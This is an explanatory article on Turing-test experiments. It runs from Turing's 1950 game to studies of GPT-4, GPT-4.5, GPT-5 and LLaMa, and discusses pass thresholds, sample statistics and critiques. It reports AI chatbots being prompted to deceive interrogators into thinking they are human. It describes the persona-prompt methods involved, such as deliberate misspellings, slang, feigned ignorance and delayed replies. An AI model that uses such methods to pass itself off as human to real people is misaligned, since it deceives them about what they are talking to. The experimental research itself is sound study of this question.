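# Turing-test experiments on whether people can identify chatbots in conversation

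## Turing's imitation game and how a result is scored

A Turing test is an experiment in which a person chats by text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a human or a machine. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and computer pioneer, proposed the idea in 1950. For decades the test was mostly a subject for philosophers and small contests, because no program could keep up an open conversation for long. Chatbots could do this by the early 2020s, and since 2023 several research teams have run the test on large numbers of people. In these experiments, the *interrogator* asks the questions and gives the verdict, and the *witness*, a human or an AI, answers them and tries to pass as human.

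### The game and the forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He began with a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them typed questions and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man played it.

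Turing is a little unclear about what the machine should imitate. Read literally, his paper has the machine pretend to be a woman, as the man did. Later in the paper, a man plays against the machine, and most researchers now use a version in which a human and a machine both claim to be the human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) see some merit in having a man and a machine both pose as women, since both witnesses then have to deceive. But the interrogator would not know a machine might be present, and so might not probe for one.

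Turing also described a version with a single hidden player. In a 1952 radio discussion, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he imagined a jury whose members each question one witness, which may be a person or a computer. He saw a risk that jurors who dreaded being fooled would answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

The most quoted number in Turing's 1950 paper comes from a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. He never fixed a length for the game, a number of rounds or a passing score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable, so the test could still be a good one even if the forecast was badly wrong. Many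 people have nevertheless turned the forecast into a pass mark, under which a machine passes by fooling 30% of interrogators.

### Language models and prompts

Most machines in recent tests are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then adjust it using feedback on its answers. In a chat, the model generates each reply piece by piece, based on the conversation so far and a *prompt*, a set of written instructions that the interrogator never sees.

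The same model can write very differently under different prompts. With no prompt, it would probably fail by admitting that it is an AI. A *no-persona prompt* tells the model to pass as human and supplies context, such as the rules of the game and recent news. A *persona prompt* adds a character and a style of typing. Jones and Bergen used one in 2023 that described someone young and a bit sassy who types mostly in lowercase, never writes a sentence when a word or two is enough, and is bad at math. The experimenters also delay the model's messages, because a full reply after half a second would reveal that it came from a machine.

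### Two designs

In a *two-party test*, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is a human or an AI. The main measure is the *pass rate*, the share of games in which interrogators judge a given kind of witness, human or AI, to be human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, chose the two-party design partly because it is easier to run. It also means that a machine's result does not depend on how humanlike a human witness in the same game seems.

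In a *three-party test*, the interrogator talks to a human and an AI at the same time and says which is the human. Researchers score this test by the *win rate*, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the AI as the human. For either design, they can also report *interrogator accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are correct.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives two reasons why the three-party game should be harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the AI with a real person on the same screen, while a two-party interrogator has only a mental picture of how people talk. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is an AI. In a two-party test, interrogators have to guess how common the bots are, and someone who guesses badly may call nearly everyone human or nearly everyone a machine.

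### What counts as passing

Researchers and contest organizers have used three thresholds. The lowest, 30%, comes from Turing's forecast. It is hard to defend as a standard of indistinguishability, because random guessing between two witnesses is right half the time, and an interrogator who is right 70% of the time can clearly tell them apart to some degree.

The second threshold is 50%, and it has a better rationale, because it is the score a machine would get if interrogators were guessing. In a two-party test, though, it is less decisive than it looks. Suppose interrogators judge an AI to be human in 50% of games and judge real humans to be human in 65%. (These figures are invented, but not far from what experiments have found.) Over 100 games with the AI they are right 50 times, and over 100 games with humans they are right 65 times. Their accuracy over equal numbers of each is

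(50 + 65) / 2 = 57.5%.

So people can still tell the two apart a little, even though the AI has reached 50%. More generally, with equal numbers of human and AI witnesses,

accuracy = 50% + (human pass rate − AI pass rate) / 2.

The gap between the two pass rates measures how well interrogators tell the AI from humans. If the interrogators became more suspicious, the AI's rate might fall to 40% and the humans' to 55%. If they became more trusting, the rates might be 60% and 75%. Accuracy is 57.5% in every case, but the AI's pass rate exceeds 50% only when the interrogators are more trusting. A pass rate alone therefore reflects both how well people discriminate and how ready they are to say "human". Overall accuracy, in turn, depends on the mix of witnesses. If three quarters of the witnesses in the first example had been human, accuracy would have been about 61% with no change in anyone's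 skill.

This is the argument for the third threshold, the rate at which interrogators judge real humans to be human. An AI that matches it is judged human as often as real people are. Jones and Bergen called this the more stringent test in 2023, but noted that it may be unfair to the machine, which has to deceive while the human need only be honest. The threshold also changes with what interrogators expect of chatbots. Real people might score close to 100% against poor chatbots, but as interrogators come to expect better machines, they start to suspect real people as well, and the human pass rate falls.

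A three-party test removes most of this difficulty. Every game contains one human and one AI, and the interrogator has to choose between them. Picking the AI is always an error and picking the human is always correct, so

accuracy = 100% − win rate.

If the AI wins 50% of games, interrogators are right 50% of the time, the accuracy expected from flipping a coin. General suspicion cannot shift the result, because an interrogator who distrusts both witnesses still has to name one of them as the human. When the AI wins half the games, the humans win the other half, so there is no separate human rate to compare with, and the second and third thresholds become the same.

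This holds for the interrogators as a group, under the conditions of the experiment. An average of 50% could in principle include a few people who are good at the task and a few who are reliably wrong, and it doesn't directly measure how well the same people would do with an hour instead of five minutes. People also dispute whether a machine that passes is therefore intelligent.

### The trouble with a null result

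In a Turing test, the null hypothesis is that interrogators do no better than chance, and the machine passes when the data fail to reject it. In most experiments, researchers instead look for a difference, such as a drug's effect, and see whether the data are strong enough to reject the null hypothesis that there is none.

An experiment can fail to find a difference for many reasons, even when people can tell the AI from a human. It may be too small. If an AI's true win rate is 40%, people identify it more often than not, but in 20 games it would typically win 8. A fair coin gives 8 heads or fewer in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time, so no one could reject chance on that evidence. In 500 games the same AI would win about 200, and a fair coin would almost never give so few heads in 500 tosses. A larger sample doesn't help, however, if the interrogators were bored and clicked at random,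 which would also produce a win rate of about 50%.

To guard against both problems, Jones and Bergen included a weak opponent in the same experiment. They used ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA follows simple rules to find keywords, return stock phrases, and turn the user's statements into questions by swapping the pronouns. Attentive interrogators should recognize it as a machine, so it serves as a *manipulation check*, a condition included to show that the experiment can detect a difference. Jones and Bergen *preregistered* this check for the 2024 study, filing their plan publicly before they collected the data. Their language model would pass only if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50% and the model's was not.

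ELIZA has worked as a baseline in these experiments because its low scores show that the interrogators were not all guessing. Its pass rate was 22% in both the 2023 and the 2024 two-party tests. Its win rate was 23% in the five-minute three-party tests and fell to 17% when Jones and Bergen extended the conversations to fifteen minutes. Guessing would have put all four figures close to 50%.

ELIZA's 23% win rate rules out an experiment in which nobody was trying, but it is weaker protection against missing a small difference between a model and a person. On a pessimistic reading, attentive interrogators always catch ELIZA, and it wins only when people guess at random. Since random guessers pick ELIZA half the time, 46% of the verdicts would have to be guesses. That much guessing could not produce a 50% win rate for a model that attentive interrogators can detect, but it would make the measured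 difference smaller. If the attentive interrogators were right about a model 60% of the time, overall accuracy would be only about 55%.

The pessimistic reading is probably too harsh. Some interrogators in the three-party tests gave real reasons for choosing ELIZA, such as that it was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They were paying attention, but ELIZA did not resemble the chatbots they knew. In 2023, Jones and Bergen suggested a stricter remedy, requiring the AI to score significantly *above* the baseline. That would be an ordinary positive finding, which inattention cannot produce.

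### Contests before the language models

Earlier tests had few of these safeguards. The best-known series was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest whose founder, Hugh Loebner, promised $100,000 for a program that passed in full. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organizers knew that no program could survive open questioning, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". Five of the ten judges still took the winning program for a human. Joseph Weintraub, who wrote it, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so the program's nonsense fit the topic. Three judges took a human Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

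Shieber called Weintraub's trick "PARRY's finesse", after a 1970s program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, perhaps because they would expect evasions and non sequiturs from such a patient. The Loebner Prize ended in 2020 without anyone winning the grand prize.

The most famous claim of a pass came in June 2014, when the organizers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was the first to pass the test. It played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) reported that the chatbot convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human, above the organizers' pass mark of 30%.

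Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that Turing had never set such a mark. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the same in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. The sample was also small, so a result of ten judges out of thirty is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%.

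The scoring was looser than the headline suggested. Each judge talked to a human and a machine side by side, as in a three-party test, but did not have to choose between them and could mark each one as human, machine or "unsure". Warwick and Shah counted an "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine (*Can machines think?*, 2015). At least four of Goostman's ten successes were "unsure" verdicts, so at most six of the thirty judges, or 20%, called it human. Four of those six also called the real person human, so they had not picked the machine over the person.

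Shanahan complained that Goostman's persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, bent the rules because judges would forgive a foreign child for clumsy English and gaps in knowledge. Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, had himself said that the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything. Warwick and Shah replied that any machine needs some character to pass as human, and that in most of the ten conversations Goostman never revealed the basis of its character. Their point is fair but doesn't fully answer the complaint, which applies equally to a prompt that makes a language model careless with spelling and bad at math. The three-party rule offers a partial answer. Goostman's judges could excuse an odd reply and call both witnesses human. Under the three-party rule, the interrogator must pick one, so the machine is chosen only if it seems more convincing than the person. Large language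 models have since reached 50% under that rule.

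## Two-party tests, 2023 to 2025: "Human or Not" and GPT-4

The first large Turing tests of language models all used the two-party design. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so their pass rates are a poor guide to current models. The experiments still matter because later tests reused their prompts and methods, and because the results of the best-known paper only partly support its title.

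### "Human or Not"

In spring 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs put a game online in which a player chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, counted more than 1.5 million players and 10 million guesses in the first month.

Messages could have at most 100 characters, players had 20 seconds to write and send each one, and nobody could send two in a row. In most chats, each side sent four or five messages. Players did not have to register and could play as often as they liked.

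The developers built the bots on several models, including GPT-4, AI21's own Jurassic-2 and a model from Cohere, and gave each bot a persona prompt. One bot, Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro, wrote without capitals, misspelled words and refused to answer factual questions. Another played Moses, looking for company on the way to the promised land. The prompt for Henry, a vet in Honolulu, included that morning's local weather, headlines and tweets, because many players tried to catch the bots by asking about current events. Some bots left the chat in response to offensive messages.

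Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, 73% of games with humans and 60% of games with bots, so the bots passed as human in 40% of their games. The overall figure implies that roughly three in five guesses were about human partners, since equal numbers of each would have given 66.5%. Jannai and colleagues pointed out that 68% is just within Turing's forecast of no more than 70%, although Turing had assumed five minutes of questions.

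The large sample makes these percentages very precise, but it doesn't fix the flaws in the design. Every player was both interrogator and witness, and had to spend some of those four or five short messages proving they were human. Jones and Bergen made this criticism, and added that the game had no weak opponent such as ELIZA to show whether players were really trying. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also criticizes the length of the chats, and calls the game "a very simple version of the Turing test".

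Many people also pretended to be bots, a less expected problem. The developers had tried to discourage this by never telling players what a human partner had guessed about them. Variants of "As an AI language model" were still among the most common phrases in humans' messages. If these players fooled their partners, the 73% would understate how recognizable people are when they behave normally.

Most "Human or Not" players who pretended to be bots probably didn't fool their partners. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, partners correctly identified players who used AI-like phrases as human 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than average. The more successful impostors reused replies that bots had given them in earlier games, and a search for AI-like phrases would miss many of those replies. The pretending also helped the real bots, because when a bot wrote nonsense, players often decided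 it was a human doing a bad impression of a bot.

### turingtest.live

Jones and Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, tried to fix several of these problems on a public website, turingtest.live. They gave the two players separate roles: the interrogator wrote first and asked the questions, and the witness only had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Games lasted up to five minutes, and messages could be up to 300 characters long. The interrogator then gave a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and, optionally, a reason. The site made people wait about as long for an AI partner as for a human one, so that the wait would not reveal which they had.

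The AI witnesses were 45 combinations of a model (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5), a prompt, and a temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA and one of AI21's published prompts. The 1,979 participants completed 6,845 games, but the analysis covers 4,730. Almost all of the discarded games came from interrogators who had already met an AI three times in a row, often because no other human was online, and so had good reason to expect another.

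GPT-4's pass rate depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 6% with the worst to 49.7% with the best. GPT-3.5 reached 20% with its best prompt, ELIZA 22% and human witnesses 66%. Some accounts give lower figures for GPT-4 because Jones and Bergen published a first version of the study in October 2023, in which GPT-4's best prompt reached 41%, ELIZA 27% and humans 63%.

The winning prompt, code-named "Dragon", was the one with the sassy young persona, and much of the rest of it was about restraint. The character had heard of the site on TikTok, thought it might be fun, and wasn't really going to try to convince anyone of anything. The character could use "bet" and "fr" very occasionally but never dated slang such as "innit", shouldn't overdo the misspellings, especially early on, and might take a while to warm up to a stranger. The prompt then gave practical information, including the rules,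 recent news, the top songs on the charts, and a name, city and local time for the witness.

Dragon was a light edit of another prompt, "Sierra", that made the character a little less informal. Sierra's pass rate was 39%. Dragon's pass rate fell to 30% at a lower temperature and to 35% when the prompt asked for fewer spelling errors, though these results come from only 80 and 57 games. With GPT-3.5, Dragon's pass rate was 14% in 28 games. Jones and Bergen said they often could not tell what made a prompt work, and that similar edits to other prompts had failed.

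The way the site chose its AI witnesses complicates these comparisons. Before each AI game, the software drew a random number for every witness from a distribution based on its wins and losses so far, weighted by the interrogators' confidence, and the witness with the highest number played. Witnesses with good records therefore played more often. This is an efficient way to find a strong prompt among dozens, but it gives very uneven samples. Dragon played 855 games, and the worst GPT-4 prompt played 18. A prompt that was unlucky in its first few games had little chance to recover, so the lowest rates are uncertain and probably too low.

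Dragon also faced less experienced interrogators than the other witnesses did. The interrogator had never played before in 709 of Dragon's 855 games, compared with only 87 of the 446 games played by November, a weaker GPT-4 prompt. Dragon leads November by 50% to 31% over all games, but by only 51% to 43% in interrogators' first games. Dragon may well have been the better prompt, but part of its lead came from facing beginners.

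The comparison with humans holds up better. In first games the humans' pass rate was 63%, still 12 points above Dragon's.

The players were volunteers who had found the site through social media, and they had no financial incentive to do well. As in AI21's game, some human witnesses trolled their interrogators by pretending to be an AI, which would lower the human pass rate. In the games that Jones and Bergen analyzed, five witnesses in six were AIs, and interrogators tended to answer "AI", which would lower the pass rates of both humans and AIs. Jones and Bergen called the results "ambiguous" on whether GPT-4 could pass.

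Their trial of AI21's prompt gives some idea of how much the test's format matters. With that prompt, GPT-4 passed in 21% of 43 games, no better than ELIZA, while the bots in "Human or Not" had averaged 40%. One prompt may not represent all of AI21's bots, and 43 games is a small sample, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if bots pass more easily in two hurried minutes than in five minutes with someone whose only job is to question them.

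### The preregistered test of GPT-4

In 2024 Jones and Bergen ran a smaller and much better controlled experiment. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a paid research platform, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as human witnesses. The other four were interrogators, with each group questioning either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Each person played only once, so nobody had practice from earlier games or faced several AI opponents in a row. The researchers also excluded anyone who had used the public site. Each kind of witness played 100 or 101 games.

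Both language models used the Dragon prompt, with newer headlines and a new backstory in which the witness was a fellow Prolific worker. The prompt had won the public competition, so its score there could have been partly luck. The new experiment tested it on new people, with the analysis fixed in advance.

Jones and Bergen found pass rates of 54% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for humans. GPT-4's rate was not significantly different from 50%, with an estimated range from 44% to 63%, so it passed under the rule they had filed beforehand. Interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human gave an average confidence of 73%, which suggests they weren't guessing.

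Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5, but they found no significant difference. If 50% is the threshold for passing, GPT-3.5 also reached it, though it had done no better than ELIZA on the public site. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because the model version, the details of the prompt and the interrogators had all changed. But GPT-3.5's score rose from 14% to 50% with nearly the same prompt, which is a reason not to treat a pass rate as a fixed property of a model.

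The mix of witnesses may have led interrogators to answer "human" too often. They were told in the instructions that they would get either a human or an AI, which many people would take to mean even odds, but three quarters of them got an AI. Assuming even odds would push up the pass rates of both GPT-4 and the humans, but it should have less effect on the gap between them.

### GPT-4o and the students

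When the study appeared at a conference in June 2025, it had two additional authors, Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor, and a second experiment on undergraduates. Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had a pass rate of 77% with the same prompt, compared with 71% for the human witnesses.

*Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, describes the design in more detail. The 111 students took part for course credit and played 616 games, 395 of them with AI witnesses. Unlike the Prolific workers, they played repeatedly and switched between roles. The AI witnesses were ELIZA and GPT-4o with nine different prompts. Together, they fooled the students only 40% of the time, and overall accuracy was 64%. The 77% is therefore the result for GPT-4o with its most successful main prompt, not for GPT-4o in general.

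The results are also weak evidence that GPT-4o was more convincing than the humans. Even if all 395 AI games had used that one prompt, a gap between 77% and 71% could be due to chance. A companion experiment, in which 50 other students judged transcripts of these games, provides somewhat stronger evidence. They judged GPT-4o with that prompt to be human 84% of the time and the real humans 73% of the time. Rathi and colleagues found this difference significant, though about four readers judged each transcript, so the verdicts were not fully independent. The readers judged GPT-4o with a no-persona prompt to be human only 30% of the time.

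### Could people distinguish GPT-4 from a human?

The 2024 study is titled *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Checking that claim requires the pass rates for both human and AI witnesses. The last column below gives the accuracy interrogators would have had with equal numbers of each.

| Test | AI witness | AI pass rate | Human pass rate | Accuracy over equal numbers |
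|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not" | All bots | 40% | 73% | 66.5% |
| turingtest.live | GPT-4 (Dragon) | 49.7% | 66% | 58% |
| Preregistered test | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 56.5% |
| Student replication | GPT-4o (same prompt) | 77% | 71% | 47% |

In the preregistered test, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4 46% of the time and humans 67% of the time, an average of 56.5%. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, but that figure alone is not enough to determine whether they could tell GPT-4 from a human, because they judged real people to be human more often.

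Jones and Bergen had predicted that humans would score higher than GPT-4, and they reported the difference as significant, with p = 0.017. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) The evidence looks a little weaker than that, because comparing the humans' 68 passes in 101 games (67%) with GPT-4's 54 in 100 gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. The published test statistic matches a comparison of the humans with GPT-3.5, so it is probably a mistake.

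The preregistered test alone is compatible with an accuracy from about 50% to 63%. In the public test, which had over 1,600 games with Dragon or a human, the 16-point gap was far too large to be due to chance. Together, the two experiments suggest that people could tell this version of GPT-4 from a human slightly better than by random guessing.

The paper's title is fair if "cannot distinguish" means "cannot reliably distinguish", but too strong if read literally. An accuracy of 56.5% means six or seven more correct verdicts in a hundred than guessing would give, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the stranger they are chatting with is human.

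Whether GPT-4 passed also depends on the choice of criterion. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, separates absolute criteria, such as a 50% standard, from relative criteria, which compare the machine's performance with a human's. GPT-4 met the absolute criteria but not the relative ones. The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes Turing test* reported a pass but explained that the researchers had defined success as 50%.

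The researchers have also described the result in different ways. In May 2024 they presented it as the first robust demonstration that any system passes an interactive two-player test. Two months later, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), from the same group, described the 54% as indistinguishable from chance "but still short of the human threshold (67%)". The 2025 version kept the title but qualified the claim of a pass with "On some interpretations".

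That version's results support its title better than the original's did, because of GPT-4o. The students' average accuracy with that witness was (23 + 71) / 2 = 47%, no better than chance. The *Selected Publications* list of clic lab, Jones's current research group, summarizes the paper as showing that people judge GPT-4 human "at rates comparable to human baselines". That is fair for GPT-4o's 77% against 71% for humans, but generous for GPT-4's 54% against 67%.

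## Three-party tests, 2025 and 2026: GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the objections

By 2024 GPT-4 was passing as human in about half of its two-party games. In the first three-party tests, where interrogators could compare it with a real person, they identified it almost every time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, by Avraham Rahimov, Orel Zamler and Amos Azaria, describes two of these experiments. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten sessions of about seven minutes on WhatsApp, and the interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time.

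Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators almost certainly weren't guessing, even though ten games is a tiny sample, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 1% of the time. He concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test. Giunti disputed both this conclusion and Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had yet carried out a serious test.

### Jones and Bergen's design

Jones and Bergen released the results of two five-minute experiments in March 2025 and published them in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026 together with a longer replication. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 paid workers from Prolific, who were on average 18 years older.

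The interrogator saw the two chats side by side and wrote first in each. The software delayed each of the AI's messages based on its length and the length of the message before it. Interrogators could give their verdict before the five minutes were up. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator sent each witness only about four. That is no more than in a two-minute chat on "Human or Not", because the interrogator was holding two conversations at once.

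Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. Each interrogator met four AI witnesses, one per round: GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of these two models with a no-persona prompt, and a weaker system (ELIZA, or GPT-4o with the no-persona prompt). This avoided a problem with the public website, where some AI witnesses had faced far more beginners than others.

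The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had first tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that did best. The no-persona prompt gave the models the same background information, including facts the human witnesses would know, such as current psychology courses or the pay on Prolific.

### The five-minute results

The win rates were as follows:

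| AI witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games, or 72.8%. If the games are independent, the standard error is

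√(0.728 × 0.272 / 254) ≈ 2.8 percentage points,

and a rough 95% interval is 72.8% ± 1.96 × 2.8 points, or about 67% to 78%. Independence is a fair assumption here, because each interrogator met this witness only once, though the same person could be the human witness in several of the games. Even the bottom of the range is far above 50%. Interrogators were not merely unsure which witness was the person. They usually chose the machine, in both populations.

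LLaMa's result is less clear. The students picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games. The paper gives two different test statistics for this result, so the count is a better guide. A fair coin would give 49 heads or fewer in 108 tosses about one time in five, so the students may well have been guessing. The Prolific workers picked LLaMa in 90 of 139 games, significantly more often than chance. The 19-point gap between the groups is unlikely to be luck (p is about 0.002), so the average of 56% depends partly on how many people from each group took part. All six AI witnesses did worse with the students, perhaps because students could ask each other about campus life.

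The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. The same interrogators talked to models with and without the persona, so this is much better evidence of a persona effect than the comparisons on the public website. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA.

With Prolific workers, the no-persona models had win rates of 42% and 47%. Neither was significantly below 50%, so on a literal reading of the rule, both models passed in that group. But GPT-4.5's 42% comes from 76 games, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 53%. Jones and Bergen sensibly did not treat these results as a robust pass.

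### Fifteen minutes

Turing's forecast specified five minutes of questioning, which may be too short to expose a good imitation. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the test again with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes. The median conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead, and nobody can check how GPT-4.5 would have done under longer questioning.

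Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of its games (89 of 150), LLaMa in 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA in 17% (16 of 95). They were again no better than chance at telling the human from either language model. The evidence that they chose GPT-5 more often than the human is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 after correction for multiple tests and a rough confidence interval of 51% to 67% for GPT-5's rate.

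GPT-5's win rate of 59% is well below the 76% GPT-4.5 scored with Prolific workers, but both the model and the length of the game had changed. Jones and Bergen had also chosen the prompt partly because it worked well with GPT-4.5. The results for LLaMa and ELIZA are better evidence of the effect of the extra time, because both systems appeared in both experiments. With Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is significant alone, but both are in the direction one would expect if ten more minutes helped interrogators a little.

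### Who deserves the credit, the model or the prompt?

GPT-4.5 passed only with instructions that people had written and selected, so one could say that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote. Developers could also train a model to adopt the persona without a prompt. But Jones and Bergen concede that the models apparently could not work out how to seem human from the goal alone.

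In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. An experiment in Finland gives this some support, because a language model wrote the persona prompt. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned test to the model in a few sentences and asked it to suggest a prompt. It suggested the persona of a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who types quickly on a phone, forgets things and sometimes gives evasive answers. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

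Segersven and Henttonen then tested ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model than any in Jones and Bergen's experiments, in Finnish. The format was closer to written questions and answers than to a live chat. Each participant sent a question to a human and the AI, saw both answers together, and repeated this at least three times. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that the model would fail, because Finnish is less common in training data and colloquial Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

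The model passed under the preregistered rule, but 36 games can establish very little. Interrogators were right in 52% of the decided verdicts, with a rough interval from 34% to 69%. They would have needed about 23 correct verdicts out of 33 for a significant result. If people could identify the human 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would fail to detect this about five times in six. The study also had no weak opponent like ELIZA, although the pattern in the interrogators' mistakes suggests that they weren't simply guessing. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that matching the length of the answers may also have helped the model. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Finns can spot such a model nearly every time, as earlier interrogators did with GPT-4.

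The prompt objection doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a stranger online is human, because anyone running a bot can also give it a good prompt. The objection has more force against the claim that the models themselves understand what makes people seem human.

A related objection, which Jones and Bergen raise themselves, is that the human witnesses got no persona or coaching. People might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The witnesses also had little to gain from trying hard, and might have done better with more motivation. The 73% win rate therefore comes from comparing a carefully prepared machine with unprepared people, and does not show that GPT-4.5 seems more human than a person can.

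### Can a machine be too convincing?

If the test is whether a machine is indistinguishable from a human, a win rate of 73% looks like a strange way to pass. Writing about GPT-4's earlier two-party result, Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never beat humans at this game. In their view, the best possible score is 50%, and anything higher means that the experimenters did something wrong.

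Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might win 73% of the time because of personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and chatbots behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a particular person does. Giunti also counts any score of 50% or more as a pass.

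This is a good argument for calling 73% a pass, but not for calling GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from a human. To pick GPT-4.5 that often, interrogators must have responded to some difference between the witnesses and taken it as a sign of humanity. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time. It is accurate to say that people could not identify the human, since they were systematically wrong about which witness it was. LLaMa came closer to being indistinguishable, at least among the students.

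People can also miss differences that a simple statistical classifier detects. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Participants told the human and the model apart better than chance with both models, but found GPT-5 harder. The classifier, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, could still separate GPT-5's answers from the humans' about 92% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4.

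People judged single answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the percentages don't carry over to a Turing test. They do show that a low score for the interrogators doesn't necessarily mean the texts are alike. The wording of the task also mattered. People did worse when Zhao and colleagues asked them to find the human's answer, as a three-party test does, than when asked to find the AI's.

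### Ordinary interrogators with nothing at stake

Jones and Bergen's interrogators were lay people who earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. Rahimov and colleagues add that nobody checked whether participants had understood the instructions, and that switching between the two roles may have confused them. Nearly a quarter of interrogators chose ELIZA as the human, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign that the setup was flawed. Jones and Bergen defend using lay interrogators because most researchers regard them as part of the standard test, but agree that experts, or people with money at stake, might do better.

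Rahimov and colleagues ran a stricter version of the test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online tasks. Each person kept one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. If the interrogator was right, both humans earned a bonus that raised their pay from $0.50 to $1. The chats lasted five minutes and had about 14 messages each, compared with eight in Jones and Bergen's study. Interrogators identified the AI in 27 of 29 games when it had no persona prompt and in 22 of 31 when it had one.

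The AI was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1/400 as many parameters as the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen tested. Interrogators might have identified it just as often without the quiz and the bonus, so the experiment can't show that stricter conditions would expose GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The persona prompt seems to have helped even this small model.

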